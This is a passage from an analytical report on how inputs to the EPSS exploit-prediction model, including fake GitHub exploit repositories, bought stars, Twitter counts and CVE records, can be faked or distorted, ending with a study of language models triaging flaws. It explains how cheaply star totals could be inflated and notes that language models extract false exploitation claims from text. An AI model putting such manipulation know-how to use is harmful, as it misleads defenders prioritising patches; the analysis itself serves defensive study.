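This calculation is only illustrative, because a signal's effect depends on the CVE's other signals. Log4Shell's far larger swing over a single Metasploit module suggests that fake exploit code could have a greater effect than Ikar's small rise.

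### Other reasons the score may have risen

Ikar changed two signals at once on one CVE and did not track a similar CVE for comparison. The test therefore cannot separate the effect of the repository from that of the tweets, or either from a change in EPSS itself.

Several EPSS scores changed on 17 December 2024, two days before Ikar's article appeared. cvelogic's *CVE-2017-1300* page shows that flaw rising from 0.12% to 0.16%, the same 0.04-point increase as CVE-2017-1235, although no similar test of it is known. On the same day, CVE-2017-12170 fell from 0.16% to 0.14%, CVE-2024-0413 rose from 0.28% to 0.60%, and CVE-2017-8635 rose from 43.45% to 59.70%. The score for CVE-2017-1325, however, stayed the same from March 2023 to March 2025. Ikar does not date the rise in CVE-2017-1235, so it is unclear whether it was part of the same event.

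The histories also weaken Ikar's argument that a stable score makes coincidence unlikely. The score of CVE-2017-1300 also rose, after staying flat since version 3 of EPSS arrived in March 2023. Such jumps can affect thousands of CVEs at once. *Patch Tuesday* (2025), by the security company Expel, counted 2,677 EPSS scores that changed by 10% or more on 18 November 2025 and another 2,155 on 21 November, when some of the first changes were reversed. Expel could only guess at the cause.

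The repository may not have changed the model's input. If the EPSS developers' method of identifying exploit code already rejected empty files in 2024, the flag stayed off. Or the flag may already have been on. In June 2025, the *CVE-2017-1235* page on the vulnerability site CVEFeed listed two Python repositories for the flaw, created on 12 July and 9 November 2024. If someone else created the July repository, Ikar's would have been the second and might have made no difference.

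The tweets may have been just as ineffective, because the developers may have dropped the Twitter counts when they removed outdated sources for version 4.

Later scores for the tested flaw can be roughly compared with those for CVE-2017-1236, another denial-of-service flaw in IBM's MQ software with the same CVSS metrics. The site Exploit Intel lists no exploit for CVE-2017-1236 on its *CVE-2017-1236* page. The site listed a score of 0.46% for that flaw and, on its *CVE-2017-1235* page, 0.60% for the tested flaw. Shodan showed a similar gap on 12 June 2026, just before version 5 of EPSS went live, with the tested flaw at the 70th percentile and CVE-2017-1236 at the 64th. A fake repository with a small, lasting effect could produce that gap, but so could the differences in the flaws' descriptions, weakness categories and affected versions.

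After version 5 launched, OpenCVE's *CVE-2017-1235* page listed a score of 2.3% for the tested flaw, nearly four times its earlier score. CVE-2017-1300's score rose by almost the same factor on launch day, from 0.18% to 0.66%, so the new model could account for the tested flaw's entire increase.

EPSS has now changed models twice since the test, and even a clear result from 2024 would be weak evidence about version 5. A repeat on the original model may still be possible, because Empirical Security's *EPSS Models*, the documentation for its paid service, mentions continued support for version 3. A better test would take several dozen similar, low-scoring CVEs and decide at random which ones get a repository, which get posts, which get both and which get neither. The effect of each kind of fake would be

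effect = (average change in CVEs with the fake) − (average change in untouched CVEs)

Subtracting one group's result from the other's would remove shifts that affect both equally, such as a change of model. The test would also put dozens of false signals into data that other people use to decide what to patch.

### How much of the exploit code on GitHub is false

The first version of the Leiden study reported that 4,893 of its 47,313 repositories, or 10.3%, showed signs of malicious intent. El Yadmani and colleagues later reduced the count to 899 of 47,285, or 1.9%.

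Most of the drop seems to come from one test. The first version compared internet addresses in the code with public blacklists and reported 2,864 malicious addresses, though it noted that an address might come from a comment, an example or a help menu. The revised version found only 22. Most of the repositories it still counted as malicious, 782 of them, contained a Windows program that malware scanners flagged for reasons unrelated to the exploit. Another 41 came from an experiment in which security researcher Curtis Brazzell published fake PoCs to see how many people would run them without reading the code.

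El Yadmani and colleagues looked for code that harms the person who runs it, so neither percentage measures how much exploit code is fake. Their count would miss an empty file and include a working exploit bundled with malware, even though that exploit could help an attacker.

VulnCheck's reviewers check whether a repository contains a valid exploit, which is closer to what matters for prediction. Their reviews determine what enters the company's commercial database. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports the company's own figures. The team reviewed more than 20,000 exploits and write-ups in 2025. In 2026 it had reviewed more than 17,800 by mid-August, a pace about 40% faster.

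GitHub supplies between 14% and 20% of the exploit code that VulnCheck tracks in a given year. The team accepted about 51% of GitHub exploits in the couple of years before 2026, and about 45% in 2026. Peterson also reports that fake exploits written by AI clearly increased during the year.

The other 55% include copies of other people's work as well as fakes, because the team rejects both. The table lists Peterson's reasons for rejection. Its last column gives a judgement about a model that uses a yes-or-no flag and does not check the code.

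| Reason for rejection | What the repository contains | Could it set a false flag? |
|---|---|---|
| Not an exploit | A placeholder, a written summary or a script that only checks for the flaw | Yes |
| Fake or AI-generated | Code that looks like an exploit but does not work | Yes |
| Malicious | Code that attacks whoever runs it | Yes, unless it also contains a working exploit |
| Pay link | An offer to sell an exploit | Yes, if the seller has no exploit |
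| Obfuscated | Code that its author has made unreadable | Possibly, since reviewers cannot easily tell what it does |
| Fork | A copy of another repository | Not by itself, if the original is genuine |

VulnCheck most often rejects a repository because it contains no exploit. One rejected repository for a flaw in Palo Alto Networks' firewall software could check whether a device was vulnerable but could not attack it. The second most common reason is fake code written by AI. AI also adds to the first group, because many repositories without an exploit contain a long AI-written summary instead. Malicious repositories are a small share, although the team sees them regularly. In one case, someone took VulnCheck's own scanner for a Juniper flaw, added a few lines that downloaded malware, and uploaded the modified version.

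### Fakes that resemble real exploits

An empty file is easy to recognise once someone opens it, but a more elaborate fake can mislead a specialist. In July 2025 h0wdy, a researcher at GreyNoise, was preparing a detection rule for CVE-2025-20337, a flaw in Cisco's Identity Services Engine (ISE), which controls who may join a company network. A write-up by the Zero Day Initiative, a vulnerability research programme, described an attack that combined this flaw with another, CVE-2025-20281, to let an outsider run commands without logging in. The write-up did not make clear which CVE number belonged to which flaw, so h0wdy looked at other PoCs on GitHub.

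One of them mentioned CVE-2025-20281 and contained a plausible request to Cisco's software, with a command hidden in a user account name. But that vulnerability concerns how the software unpacks Java objects it receives. The request also went to a different address from the one in the original write-up, and its contents looked nothing like the published example.

A tool that checked only for a CVE number, a product name and some code would have accepted the fake. h0wdy became suspicious after comparing it with the original research, then asked specialists at VulnCheck. Without their help, h0wdy says, the fake could have wasted a whole day. The next day, h0wdy found that traffic collected by GreyNoise contained a broken exploit for a different Cisco flaw, so someone had sent that exploit over a network.

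Peterson analyses a similar fake for CVE-2026-55200, a memory-corruption flaw in libssh2, a library that programs use for encrypted connections. A PoC had appeared the day after the flaw became public, and imitations followed. The text file in one of them repeated VulnCheck's description of the flaw at much greater length. The program waited for the victim's machine to connect back, as the machine would after a successful break-in. But the program could not trigger the flaw, because it used no encryption and an attacker can reach the faulty code only by sending data with a particular cipher. Peterson considers this fake about as convincing as AI-written ones get.

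### Which fakes could change a score

Researchers had already published genuine exploit details for both of the flaws that these fakes claimed to exploit. According to Peterson, when a CVE has publicity and a valid PoC, many AI-written repositories for it almost always follow. These imitations don't change the input to a model that records only whether exploit code exists, because the valid PoC has already set that flag.

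A model that counts repositories is more exposed to fakes. Robin The collected more than 93,000 repositories that referred to 6,531 CVEs, an average of about 14 per CVE. Most were forks, so a high count often reflects copying. Many fake repositories would further raise the counts for flaws that already attract attention.

A yes-or-no flag is most vulnerable when no genuine exploit is public. Someone might publish a fake in the first hours after a flaw is disclosed, before anyone has written a working exploit, or choose an obscure flaw that nobody has exploited, as Ikar did. To estimate the damage, researchers would need to know how many CVEs have only false exploit code. VulnCheck's acceptance rate doesn't show this because it counts repositories, and dozens of rejected repositories may concern one famous flaw that also has a real exploit.

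Peterson says many commercial prioritisation products treat GitHub PoCs as signs of risk without validating or filtering them. Peterson does not name the products, and VulnCheck has an interest in the claim because it sells exploit data that its staff have reviewed.

Fake exploits can stay online for more than a year. In May 2023, 13 months after collecting the repositories and six months after reporting their findings to GitHub, El Yadmani and colleagues found that 851 of the 899 malicious ones were still there. By contrast, Peterson says GitHub removed almost every repository that the VulnCheck team reported, usually within a week.

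An empty repository contains no malware, so people may have less reason to report it. In May 2026, Exploit Intel's *CVE-2017-1235* page still listed a repository with the same name as Ikar's. The site had labelled it a stub but counted it as the only known exploit for the flaw.

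## Counts of posts, mentions and GitHub stars

An attention count records how many people posted about a flaw, wrote about it or starred its exploit code, so it can separate a famous exploit from an empty repository, which a yes-or-no flag for exploit code cannot do. EPSS has used counts of Twitter posts, then mentions on websites and, since June 2026, popularity on GitHub. GitHub popularity picks out many flaws that attackers use, but stars are cheap to buy, and the form of the count that EPSS adopted is easier to inflate than the one researchers tested. Nobody has yet shown that fake stars changed an EPSS score.

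### Why attention predicts attacks

A GitHub star is a kind of public bookmark. Someone who stars an exploit's repository may want to run the exploit, write a detection rule for it or read it later, and the count rises by one in each case. A star is therefore not evidence of an attack, and an attacker can download the code without starring it.

Attention can still predict attacks, because a severe flaw in widely used software interests researchers, journalists and criminals. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya, 2026) reports exploit repositories for 7.5% of the CVEs since 2018 with critical severity scores, but only 1.4% of those scoring below 4. A popular exploit also reaches more people who might use it.

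In the same data, the median gap between a CVE's publication and its first exploit repository on GitHub fell from six days in 2024 to one day in 2025. A count can therefore start to rise while detection engineers are still writing a rule for the attack.

Bought stars, like an empty repository, change the model's input without making an attack any more likely.

### The end of the Twitter counts

Cyentia's *The Death of Infosec Twitter* (2023) describes how the research firm collected posts for EPSS. Collection began on 12 July 2021 and at first averaged 1,272 original posts about CVEs per weekday and 463 per weekend day. In the last three weeks of the data, the weekday average had fallen to 333.

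By the final two weeks, roughly three-quarters of the remaining posts came from bots. The average was 272 posts a day, but only 66 after Cyentia tried to remove bots that announce new CVEs. With so few people posting, a small number of fake posts would also have stood out more.

Twitter then ended the free access that Cyentia had relied on. *RIP Twitter API* (Murtfeldt, Alterman and colleagues, 2024) puts the price of enterprise access at $42,000 a month. Cyentia decided that the shrinking data was not worth paying for, and its collection stopped on 12 July 2023, four months after version 3 of EPSS launched. Jacobs and colleagues had built three counts into that version, the longest covering 90 days. Unless the developers found another source, all three would have reached zero for every CVE by mid-October.

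This helps explain Ikar's test on CVE-2017-1235. Ikar published the result 17 months after the collection ended, so the machine-written tweets almost certainly never reached the model, and any increase in the score from the test would have come from the empty repository.

Version 4 added mentions on websites and feeds, which are harder for an outsider to fake than posts. How much harder depends on which sites the model covers and how it counts repeated stories. Empirical Security did not list the sites or explain whether ten copies of one story count as ten mentions.

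### The GitHub Popularity Metric

The GitHub count in version 5 comes from the GitHub Popularity Metric (GPM), which Akhoundali and colleagues developed at Leiden University. For a CVE c, it is

GPM(c) = number of different users who created, starred or forked at least one repository tied to c

Each user adds at most 1 to a CVE's total, so someone who publishes three exploits for it and stars ten others still counts once.

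The team searched for repositories that mention a CVE number in their name, description, tags or introductory text. By 11 February 2026 they had found 19,024 repositories that named exactly one CVE, covering 7,978 CVEs. They left repositories that named several CVEs out of the main analysis, because a star on one of those does not show which CVE interested the user. They did not test whether any of the code worked.

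They then compared popularity with a combined list of 4,610 CVEs with reported exploitation, mostly from the CISA and VulnCheck lists. A cut-off of 12 users gave the best balance of efficiency and coverage. The shares in this table are calculated from their counts.

| CVEs | Number | On an exploited list | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repository in the main analysis | About 325,000 | 3,212 | 1.0% |
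| GPM of 1 to 11 | 5,966 | 525 | 8.8% |
| GPM of 12 or more | 2,012 | 873 | 43.4% |

A yes-or-no flag already separates the first row from the other two. Popularity adds real information by also separating 8.8% from 43.4%.

A rule of patching every CVE with a GPM of at least 12 would have an efficiency of 873/2,012, or 43.4%. It would find 873 of the 1,398 exploited CVEs that had a repository, or 62.4%. The F1 score combines the two percentages into a single number, with 1 as a perfect result:

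F1 = 2 × 0.434 × 0.624 / (0.434 + 0.624) ≈ 0.51

This overstates the metric's performance because it leaves out exploited CVEs that have no repository. Against all 4,610 listed CVEs, coverage is only 18.9% and F1 drops to 0.26. But the lists are incomplete. EPSS's partners have recorded exploitation of about four times as many CVEs, so attackers have probably exploited some of the 1,139 popular flaws that were on no list.

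The exact cut-off matters little. The best value ranged from 11 to 27 between 2020 and 2026, but using one year's cut-off the following year never lowered F1 by more than 0.014.

About a third of the popular CVEs, 658 of the 2,012, had no other warning sign among those the team checked. They were on no list of exploited flaws, had an EPSS score below 0.4, and appeared in neither Metasploit nor the scanner Nuclei. Akhoundali and colleagues see these as flaws that other sources may have overlooked, and their work led MITRE, which maintains the CVE list, to publish several rejected CVEs. But defenders have little other evidence to check such a flaw's popularity, so successfully faked popularity would look much the same.

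### Popularity before and after KEV listing

GPM would be useless for prediction if people starred exploits only after CISA had announced the attacks, so Akhoundali and colleagues compared GitHub activity before and after CVEs were added to CISA's KEV list. The 412 CVEs averaged 176 interactions in their busiest 30 days before listing and 14 in their busiest 30 days afterwards. They conclude that the metric is "predictive rather than reactive".

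The result shows that KEV listing did not make these exploits popular. But the test included only CVEs with some GitHub activity in the period before listing, so it excluded flaws whose first exploit appeared later. Those 412 CVEs were just over a quarter of the 1,513 then on CISA's list.

A bigger problem is that vulnerabilities are added to KEV late, so attention can come before the listing but after the first attack. The first GitHub repositories for CVE-2021-40444, a Microsoft flaw that the paper presents as a success for early warning, contained exploits that attackers were already using. A stricter test would check whether popularity rose before sensors first detected exploitation, but the team had no access to that data.

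They also compared each CVE's running total of interactions with its EPSS score over time. The median rank correlation was 0.41 for EPSS version 3 and 0.33 for version 4, where 1 means the two always rose together. Some of this moderate agreement may be an artefact, because a running total never falls and so correlates with any score that drifts upwards.

### What changed when EPSS adopted the metric

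According to Akhoundali and colleagues, version 5 of EPSS uses a modified count that adds up stars, forks and watches (subscriptions to a repository's updates) without removing repeat users. They mention technical reasons for the change but give no details.

The table shows how the change affects the cost of a fake, assuming that version 5 adds together all the repositories tied to a CVE.

| Activity around one CVE | Original GPM | Total stars, forks and watches |
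|---|---|---|
| One user publishes a repository and 11 others star it | 12 | 11 |
| One user publishes a repository and four others each star, fork and watch it | 5 | 12 |
| One user publishes 12 repositories and stars each of them | 1 | 12 |

Under the original rule, a fake total of 12 requires 12 accounts. With simple totals, a few accounts are enough, or even one account with several repositories. Accounts are the harder part to supply because GitHub can ban them, and a seller then has to replace them.

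The totals could also count every star twice by accident if EPSS uses GitHub's "watchers_count" data field. According to GitHub's developer documentation, that field holds the number of stars because of a change in 2012, and a different field holds the number of watchers. Akhoundali and colleagues do not specify which field EPSS uses.

It is unclear how much a given number of stars changes a score. The cut-off of 12 does not apply to EPSS, because its decision trees learn their own cut-offs and the Leiden team tested only the number of distinct users. If one tree tests whether a CVE has more than 50 interactions, a rise from 5 to 40 would not affect that test, but a rise from 50 to 51 could change the score. Empirical Security did not mention GitHub popularity when it explained why version 5 performs better, so the input may have a large influence or hardly any.

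### The market for fake stars

GitHub stars are easy to buy. In July 2024 He and colleagues found sellers who charged between $0.10 and about $2 a star, usually with a minimum order of 50 or 100. At $0.12 each, 50 stars cost $6. Some sellers promised delivery within hours.

To measure the market, the researchers built StarScout and ran it on a public archive of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024, containing 326 million stars. It looks for two patterns. One is the throwaway account, which stars a single repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and is never active again. The other is a group of at least 50 accounts and ten repositories in which every repository receives 25 or more stars from those accounts within 30 days. Sellers who reuse their accounts to fill orders on time tend to produce the group pattern.

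StarScout flagged about 6.0 million stars, 4.93 million of them through the group pattern. Some were on popular repositories that had probably not bought any stars, and He and colleagues infer that fake accounts star such repositories to look normal. They therefore kept only repositories that had gained more than 50 suspected fake stars in one month, where the fakes made up over half of that month's stars and over a tenth of the repository's total. This left 3.81 million stars, 18,617 repositories and about 301,000 accounts.

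The researchers could not confirm that any particular star was fake, but two checks support the method. By January 2025, 90% of the remaining repositories had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. StarScout also found 81% of the repositories in a known malware campaign that used suspicious stars.

About 84% of the promoted repositories were active for less than ten days, although the accounts that starred them often stayed active much longer. Ten days is still long enough to affect patching, because teams may act on a new score at once. Removing the fake stars later would correct the count, but a team may already have spent time responding to the score.

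Fake stars attract few real ones, so anyone who wanted a high count would have to buy most of the stars. When a repository's fake stars rose by 1% in a month, its real stars rose by about 0.07% the next month, compared with 0.36% after a 1% rise in real stars. After two months, the association between fake and real stars turned negative.

The names of many deleted repositories suggest that they offered pirated software, cryptocurrency bots or game cheats, probably as bait for malware. Among the surviving repositories that He and colleagues reviewed, 23% were spam or phishing, 17% concerned AI and 13% concerned blockchains. He and colleagues did not have a category for CVE exploit code.

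Fake stars are numerous compared with the star counts they could distort. The 3.81 million suspected fakes are nearly 12 times the 325,356 stars, real or fake, that Akhoundali and colleagues found on all the exploit repositories they collected. StarScout ignores repositories with fewer than 50 suspected fakes, so it would miss a campaign of a dozen accounts, which is enough to produce a GPM of 12.

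### Star counts without names

Detecting either of StarScout's patterns requires knowing which account added each star. On 30 June 2026, two weeks after version 5 of EPSS launched, GitHub's *Upcoming access restrictions to public API endpoints and UI views* (2026) announced that only a repository's administrators and collaborators would be able to list the accounts that starred or watched it. GitHub was restricting access because spammers had been using the lists to collect people's details.

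In September 2026, GitHub announced an API endpoint that restored the history of star counts without the usernames (*New API endpoint provides privacy-safe star history data*). Tianzhou's *The New GitHub Star History API* describes the old list as giving a username, a profile link and a time for each star. The replacement gives only the number of stars per day, but it works for any public repository and has no upper limit on stars.

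An outsider can therefore still see that a repository gained 50 stars on one day and none in the following month. A burst alone is weak evidence of fraud, because real exploits have them too. CVE-2021-4034 reached a GPM of 2,074 within three days, before its official CVE record was public. To tell a bought burst from a real one, an investigator would want to know whether the accounts were new or had all starred the same unrelated repositories, which the daily totals don't show.

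The restriction makes outsiders less likely to catch someone who buys stars, though it does not lower the price of stars. It also hinders a return to the original metric, since nobody can remove repeat users from a list without names. Akhoundali and colleagues suggest using totals for new data and acknowledge that the results may differ from those they published.

Outsiders may still have some ways to check for fake stars. Hao He and colleagues took their data from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub events, and GitHub's announcement doesn't mention that archive or the lists of users who fork a repository. GitHub still has the names of users who star a repository, along with private information such as their IP addresses, so it is better placed than anyone to find fake stars.

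### A noise rate from before the attack

Akhoundali and colleagues recognise that someone could buy stars for unimportant CVEs to waste defenders' time. But they consider the data fairly clean, because one of them reviewed 200 repositories from 2018 to 2026 and found 1% noise.

That percentage reflects a narrow definition of error. The two repositories counted as noise had mistyped CVE numbers. The review counted repositories without functional code as valid, along with three that had suspicious code and seven that had disappeared from GitHub or lost their owners. Ikar's repository with its empty Python file would also have counted as valid. This standard is reasonable for measuring interest in a flaw, since people who care about a CVE may star a useless repository. But the review did not examine whether the stars came from real users.

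Random sampling also measures accidents better than deliberate fakes, because typing errors can affect any CVE, while an attacker chooses which ones to target. If someone published one fake repository for each of 30 decoys, the fakes would make up 0.16% of the 19,024 repositories. A random sample of 200 would have about a 73% chance of missing them all, even if every star on those 30 repositories were false.

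The reviewed repositories also predate June 2026, when GitHub popularity first became an input to EPSS. People already had reasons to fake popularity, but raising an EPSS score was not yet one of them.

The metric's other protection is a rule that each user can add only 1, so an attacker must control more accounts to reach a higher cut-off. Version 5 of EPSS dropped that rule.

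## Vulnerability records and the text that models read

A CVE record is harder to fake than a star count because only a CNA can publish one. But the CNA is often the company whose product has the flaw, and it can publish a record without anyone confirming that the flaw is real. A CNA can also reject a CVE, and EPSS then stops scoring it. In the best-documented rejections, there is no evidence that a company acted to lower a score, though the flaws still became less visible. Some vendors also use language models to read reports and news about vulnerabilities, so wording can affect a rating.

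### Who writes a record, and what they check

Akhoundali and colleagues report that there were 506 CNAs in February 2026. Most cover only their own products, and someone who finds a flaw in one normally has to get the CVE from that CNA. If no CNA covers the product, the finder can go to a CNA of last resort, such as MITRE or CISA.

The CNA writes the description, supplies the references, and can also add the weakness type, severity metrics and affected products. EPSS uses all of these fields, including the number of references of each type. Tags on the references show what each link leads to, such as an exploit. Akhoundali and colleagues found 59,504 references tagged as exploits for CVEs issued from 2018 to 2025, and 48% of those links led to GitHub. One GitHub repository can therefore affect a model's input in two ways, through the flag for published exploit code and through the CVE record.

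CNAs of last resort do not own the code, so they can rarely test a report in depth. *Confusing Value with Enumeration* (Schloegel, Klischies et al., 2025) describes them as assigning CVEs with little or no verification. MITRE requires only a reference that describes the flaw before it makes a record public, and the finder may have written that reference. For CVE-2021-40893, according to the finder's own page, nobody had contacted the software's maintainer.

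Some records describe behaviour that the developers intended. CVE-2020-28435 reports a command injection flaw in a JavaScript library for ffmpeg, a video tool, because one function passes its input straight to the operating system, but that function is meant to run commands. A model that looks for alarming phrases in descriptions cannot distinguish such a record from one about a serious flaw.

To find out how often developers disagree with CVEs, Schloegel and colleagues traced 1,803 CVEs that academic papers from 2020 to 2024 had claimed as discoveries. Developers had fixed or confirmed 66% and openly opposed 52, or 2.9%. For most of the rest, there was too little public information to judge. CNAs that cover other people's software had issued 49 of the 52 opposed CVEs. Vendors and projects that cover only their own products had issued the other three, and they had fixed or confirmed 499 of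 the 505 CVEs that the researchers could trace to them. That rate overstates how readily vendors accept reported flaws, because a vendor seldom opposes a CVE that it chose to issue, and a flaw that it declined to recognise would not be in the sample.

The same researchers emailed a survey about CVEs to 200 randomly chosen reviewers from four leading security conferences and asked them to pass it on to their research groups. Of the 102 respondents who had dealt with CVEs, 55 (54%) wrongly believed that someone must verify a flaw before it gets a CVE, though some may have understood "verified" loosely. The survey also found that 49% did not know that the public can see which CNA assigned a CVE, which is the first thing to check when the author of a record may have an interest in it.

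Vendors usually benefit from fewer and milder records. Several respondents said that vendors are reluctant to issue CVEs because they want to protect their reputations, and one described a vendor that refused a CVE because it would not or could not fix the bug. But a project can also have a good reason to control its own records. The Linux and Python projects became CNAs after growing frustrated that others had turned poor reports into CVEs.

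### NIST narrows its checks

Until 2026, NIST aimed to have its analysts review every CVE record and add severity scores, product lists and other details to its NVD entry, work that the agency calls enrichment. In an April notice, NIST (2026) said it had enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but the backlog had still grown. According to IT Pro's *Security experts claim the CVE program isn’t up to scratch anymore* (2025), the software security company Sonatype found no NVD severity score for 64% of the 1,552 open-source flaws it counted as disclosed in 2025. The scores that did arrive took more than six weeks on average.

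On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich everything. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) lists the three groups that still get priority:

- flaws on CISA's KEV list
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
- flaws in critical software, which includes operating systems, web browsers and network protection products

Other CVEs still appear in NVD, but NIST has not scheduled them for enrichment. Users can request enrichment by email, and staff will do it if they have time. NIST moved its backlog of CVEs from before March 2026 into the same unscheduled category.

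The number of new records has since exceeded the forecasts. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) cites a prediction of 96,000 CVEs for 2026, but *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on 18 November that the total had already passed 100,000. At their record 2025 pace, NIST's analysts could have enriched only about 38% of the CVEs that Epoch AI had counted for 2026 by 5 December.

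NIST's change makes EPSS rely more on its backup source, the data that CNAs and other authorised publishers supply. NIST also no longer routinely scores a vulnerability that the CNA has already scored, so there are fewer pairs of scores for checking whether a vendor underrates its own flaws.

Under the notice, NIST re-examines an enriched CVE whose record later changes only if it knows of a change that materially affects NIST's own data. It used to re-examine every such CVE. A CNA could now submit a cautious record, wait for NIST to enrich it and then soften the description, and NIST might never re-examine it. No such case is known. Version 3 of EPSS took its severity data from NVD, so such an edit would have changed only the description and reference inputs.

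The three priority groups limit the damage because they cover much of the software that intruders most want to attack. The records that lose a second reader therefore mostly concern less critical products. But the KEV group is of little use for prediction, because attackers have already targeted those flaws. A CNA's interest in its data does not by itself make the data worse, since a vendor usually understands its product better than a NIST analyst with thousands of records to review.

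In *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, Poireault (2026) reported in August that NIST was asking how to modernise the National Vulnerability Database for AI-powered vulnerability research. In September CISA published a framework for more accurate CVE records, with proposals on governance, participation, data infrastructure and content.

### How a rejection removes a score

An interested party may shift a few of a model's inputs by editing a CVE's description, but rejecting the CVE changes the record's status and removes the whole score.

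| Status | Meaning | Does EPSS score the CVE? |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved | A CNA has set the number aside but published no details | No |
| Published | The record is public | Yes |
| Published, with a "disputed" tag | The software's maintainers contest the flaw, but the record stands | Yes, because the record is still public |
| Rejected | The number is a duplicate or an error, or the CNA has withdrawn it | Not since version 4 |

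A company that objects to someone else's CVE for its product must go through a dispute process with several stages and show that the flaw does not exist. If the finder disagrees, MITRE may add only the "disputed" tag, and the score remains. A company that is the CNA for its product can reject the CVE on its own.

Most rejections are routine. Akhoundali and colleagues found 17,236 rejected CVEs, 5.2% of the total, and only 51 of them (0.3%) had an exploit repository on GitHub, compared with 2.4% of published CVEs. The share for rejected CVEs would probably be higher if companies often rejected flaws that attackers cared about. However, the count dates from February 2026, after the researchers had already persuaded MITRE to restore several records.

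They had found those records by looking for CVEs that were popular on GitHub but not published. The table includes the GPM for each CVE, which is the team's count of interested GitHub users.

| CVE | GPM | Earlier status | Published | Evidence of attackers' interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-21683 | 166 | Rejected | 15 March 2025 | Named in a ransomware group's leaked chats |
| CVE-2022-38694 | 496 | Rejected | 1 September 2025 | None reported |
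| CVE-2022-38691 | 81 | Rejected | 1 September 2025 | None reported |
| CVE-2023-44976 | 117 | Not published | 1 August 2025 | Used by a ransomware group |
| CVE-2024-32640 | 79 | Not published | 11 August 2025 | Attacks detected in May 2024 |

CVE-2022-38691 and CVE-2022-38694 concern mobile phone chips made by Unisoc. The security company NCC Group described flaws in the chips' read-only code in September 2022. Akhoundali and colleagues write that the affected company then signed up as a CNA and rejected CVE-2022-38691. They do not explain who rejected CVE-2022-38694 or why. They asked MITRE about that CVE on 26 August 2025, and both records were public six days later.

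The sequence of events for CVE-2022-38691 looks suspicious, but it does not establish a motive. The company may have considered the record a duplicate, disagreed about the risk, or made a mistake in an unfamiliar system. Akhoundali and colleagues attribute some wrong rejections to the complexity of the CVE process.

The loss to EPSS users was probably small. If both CVEs were already rejected when version 4 launched in March 2025, they went without a score for about five and a half months. Their scores would probably have been low anyway, because EPSS is trained mainly on data from sensors that watch network traffic, and attacking a chip's built-in code usually requires physical access to the phone. High popularity is also weak evidence of danger, since people who want to unlock their own phones star such exploits too. The rejections may have had a larger effect on vulnerability scanners,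 many of which rely on published CVEs and may not have reported the flaws at all.

CVE-2024-21683 is a stronger example of a wrong status. It was the most popular rejected CVE early in the Leiden study. A few days after the team's analysis, someone leaked internal chats from the Black Basta ransomware group that mentioned it. Once security researchers noticed, its status changed to published. The mention shows that criminals were interested in the flaw, but not that they used it successfully.

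The case is a weaker example of a lost score, because EPSS version 3 may have kept scoring the CVE while it was rejected. EPSS stopped scoring rejected CVEs only with version 4, which went live two days after this CVE became public again. The same rejection today would remove the score.

### Reserved numbers that are already public

EPSS can also miss a flaw because its CVE record has not been published yet. CNAs reserve CVE numbers to give vendors time to prepare a fix, and the details sometimes leak early. Akhoundali and colleagues found GitHub repositories for 359 CVE numbers that were absent from the public CVE list, though some of those numbers may be typos or made up.

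The delay can exceed a year. An exploit for CVE-2024-32640 appeared on 16 May 2024, and the Shadowserver Foundation, which monitors attacks across the internet, detected exploitation the same day. MITRE published the record 452 days later, after the Leiden team sent it the exploit. Until then, patching teams that relied on EPSS had no score for a flaw that attackers were using.

Shorter gaps are common. In the Leiden data, 1,603 CVEs had an exploit repository at least a day before their record appeared, about a fifth of the published CVEs that had a repository. Another 561 got their first repository on the same day as the record. A published record also may not reach every database. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software* (2025) found 47 flaws that had CVEs but no entry in NVD.

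An intruder benefits from these gaps without faking anything. A vendor could in principle prolong a gap by leaving a record in reserved status, but slow paperwork has the same effect, and outsiders can't tell the two apart.

If a tool that sorts flaws by EPSS score treats a missing score as zero, it puts unscored flaws at the bottom of the queue, even those under active attack. Listing unscored flaws separately would at least show the team what the model has not assessed.

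### Language models as readers

A language model can read a whole description instead of only checking it for fixed phrases, and can also read advisories and news. Tenable's VPR score already uses tags that generative AI assigns after reading web articles.

*Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models could triage flaws with SSVC, a decision tree that CISA developed with Carnegie Mellon University. Its four questions are whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether attackers could automate the attack, how much control it gives them, and how much harm it could do to the organisation's mission or to people. The answers lead to one of four recommendations, from "track" (keep watching) to "act" (fix it immediately).

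The researchers gave four models the records of 384 real flaws. They tested each record with 12 prompt styles and three imaginary organisations (such as a power plant and a leisure centre), and ran each combination three times, for a total of 165,888 queries. They checked answers to the first three questions against CISA's own assessments and set the correct answer to the fourth according to the organisation.

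Gemini 1.5 Flash did best at judging exploitation, with an F1 score of 0.79, and was the only model to get most of its final recommendations right. It made about 22,200 correct recommendations and 11,900 that were too urgent. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek R1 each made more overly urgent recommendations than correct ones. Prompts with worked examples generally helped.

The ranking changed on a measure that allows for luck. Cohen's kappa compares the agreement between a model and the answer key with the agreement that chance alone would produce:

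kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The weighted version penalises large errors, such as "track" instead of "act", more than small ones. On that version, only DeepSeek reached "fair" agreement, which usually means a value between about 0.2 and 0.4.

Some of the apparent overrating may come from errors in the CISA assessments used to score the models. Akhoundali and colleagues point out that these assessments draw on well-known exploit collections such as Exploit-DB but not on GitHub, so an entry of "none" for exploitation can be wrong. A model that correctly identified a public exploit would then be scored as wrong.

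All four models are now far out of date, and current ones would very likely score higher. But the test used ordinary records, so higher accuracy on it would not by itself protect against false text. A more accurate model will extract a false claim of exploitation as reliably as a true one, unless it can check the claim against other evidence.

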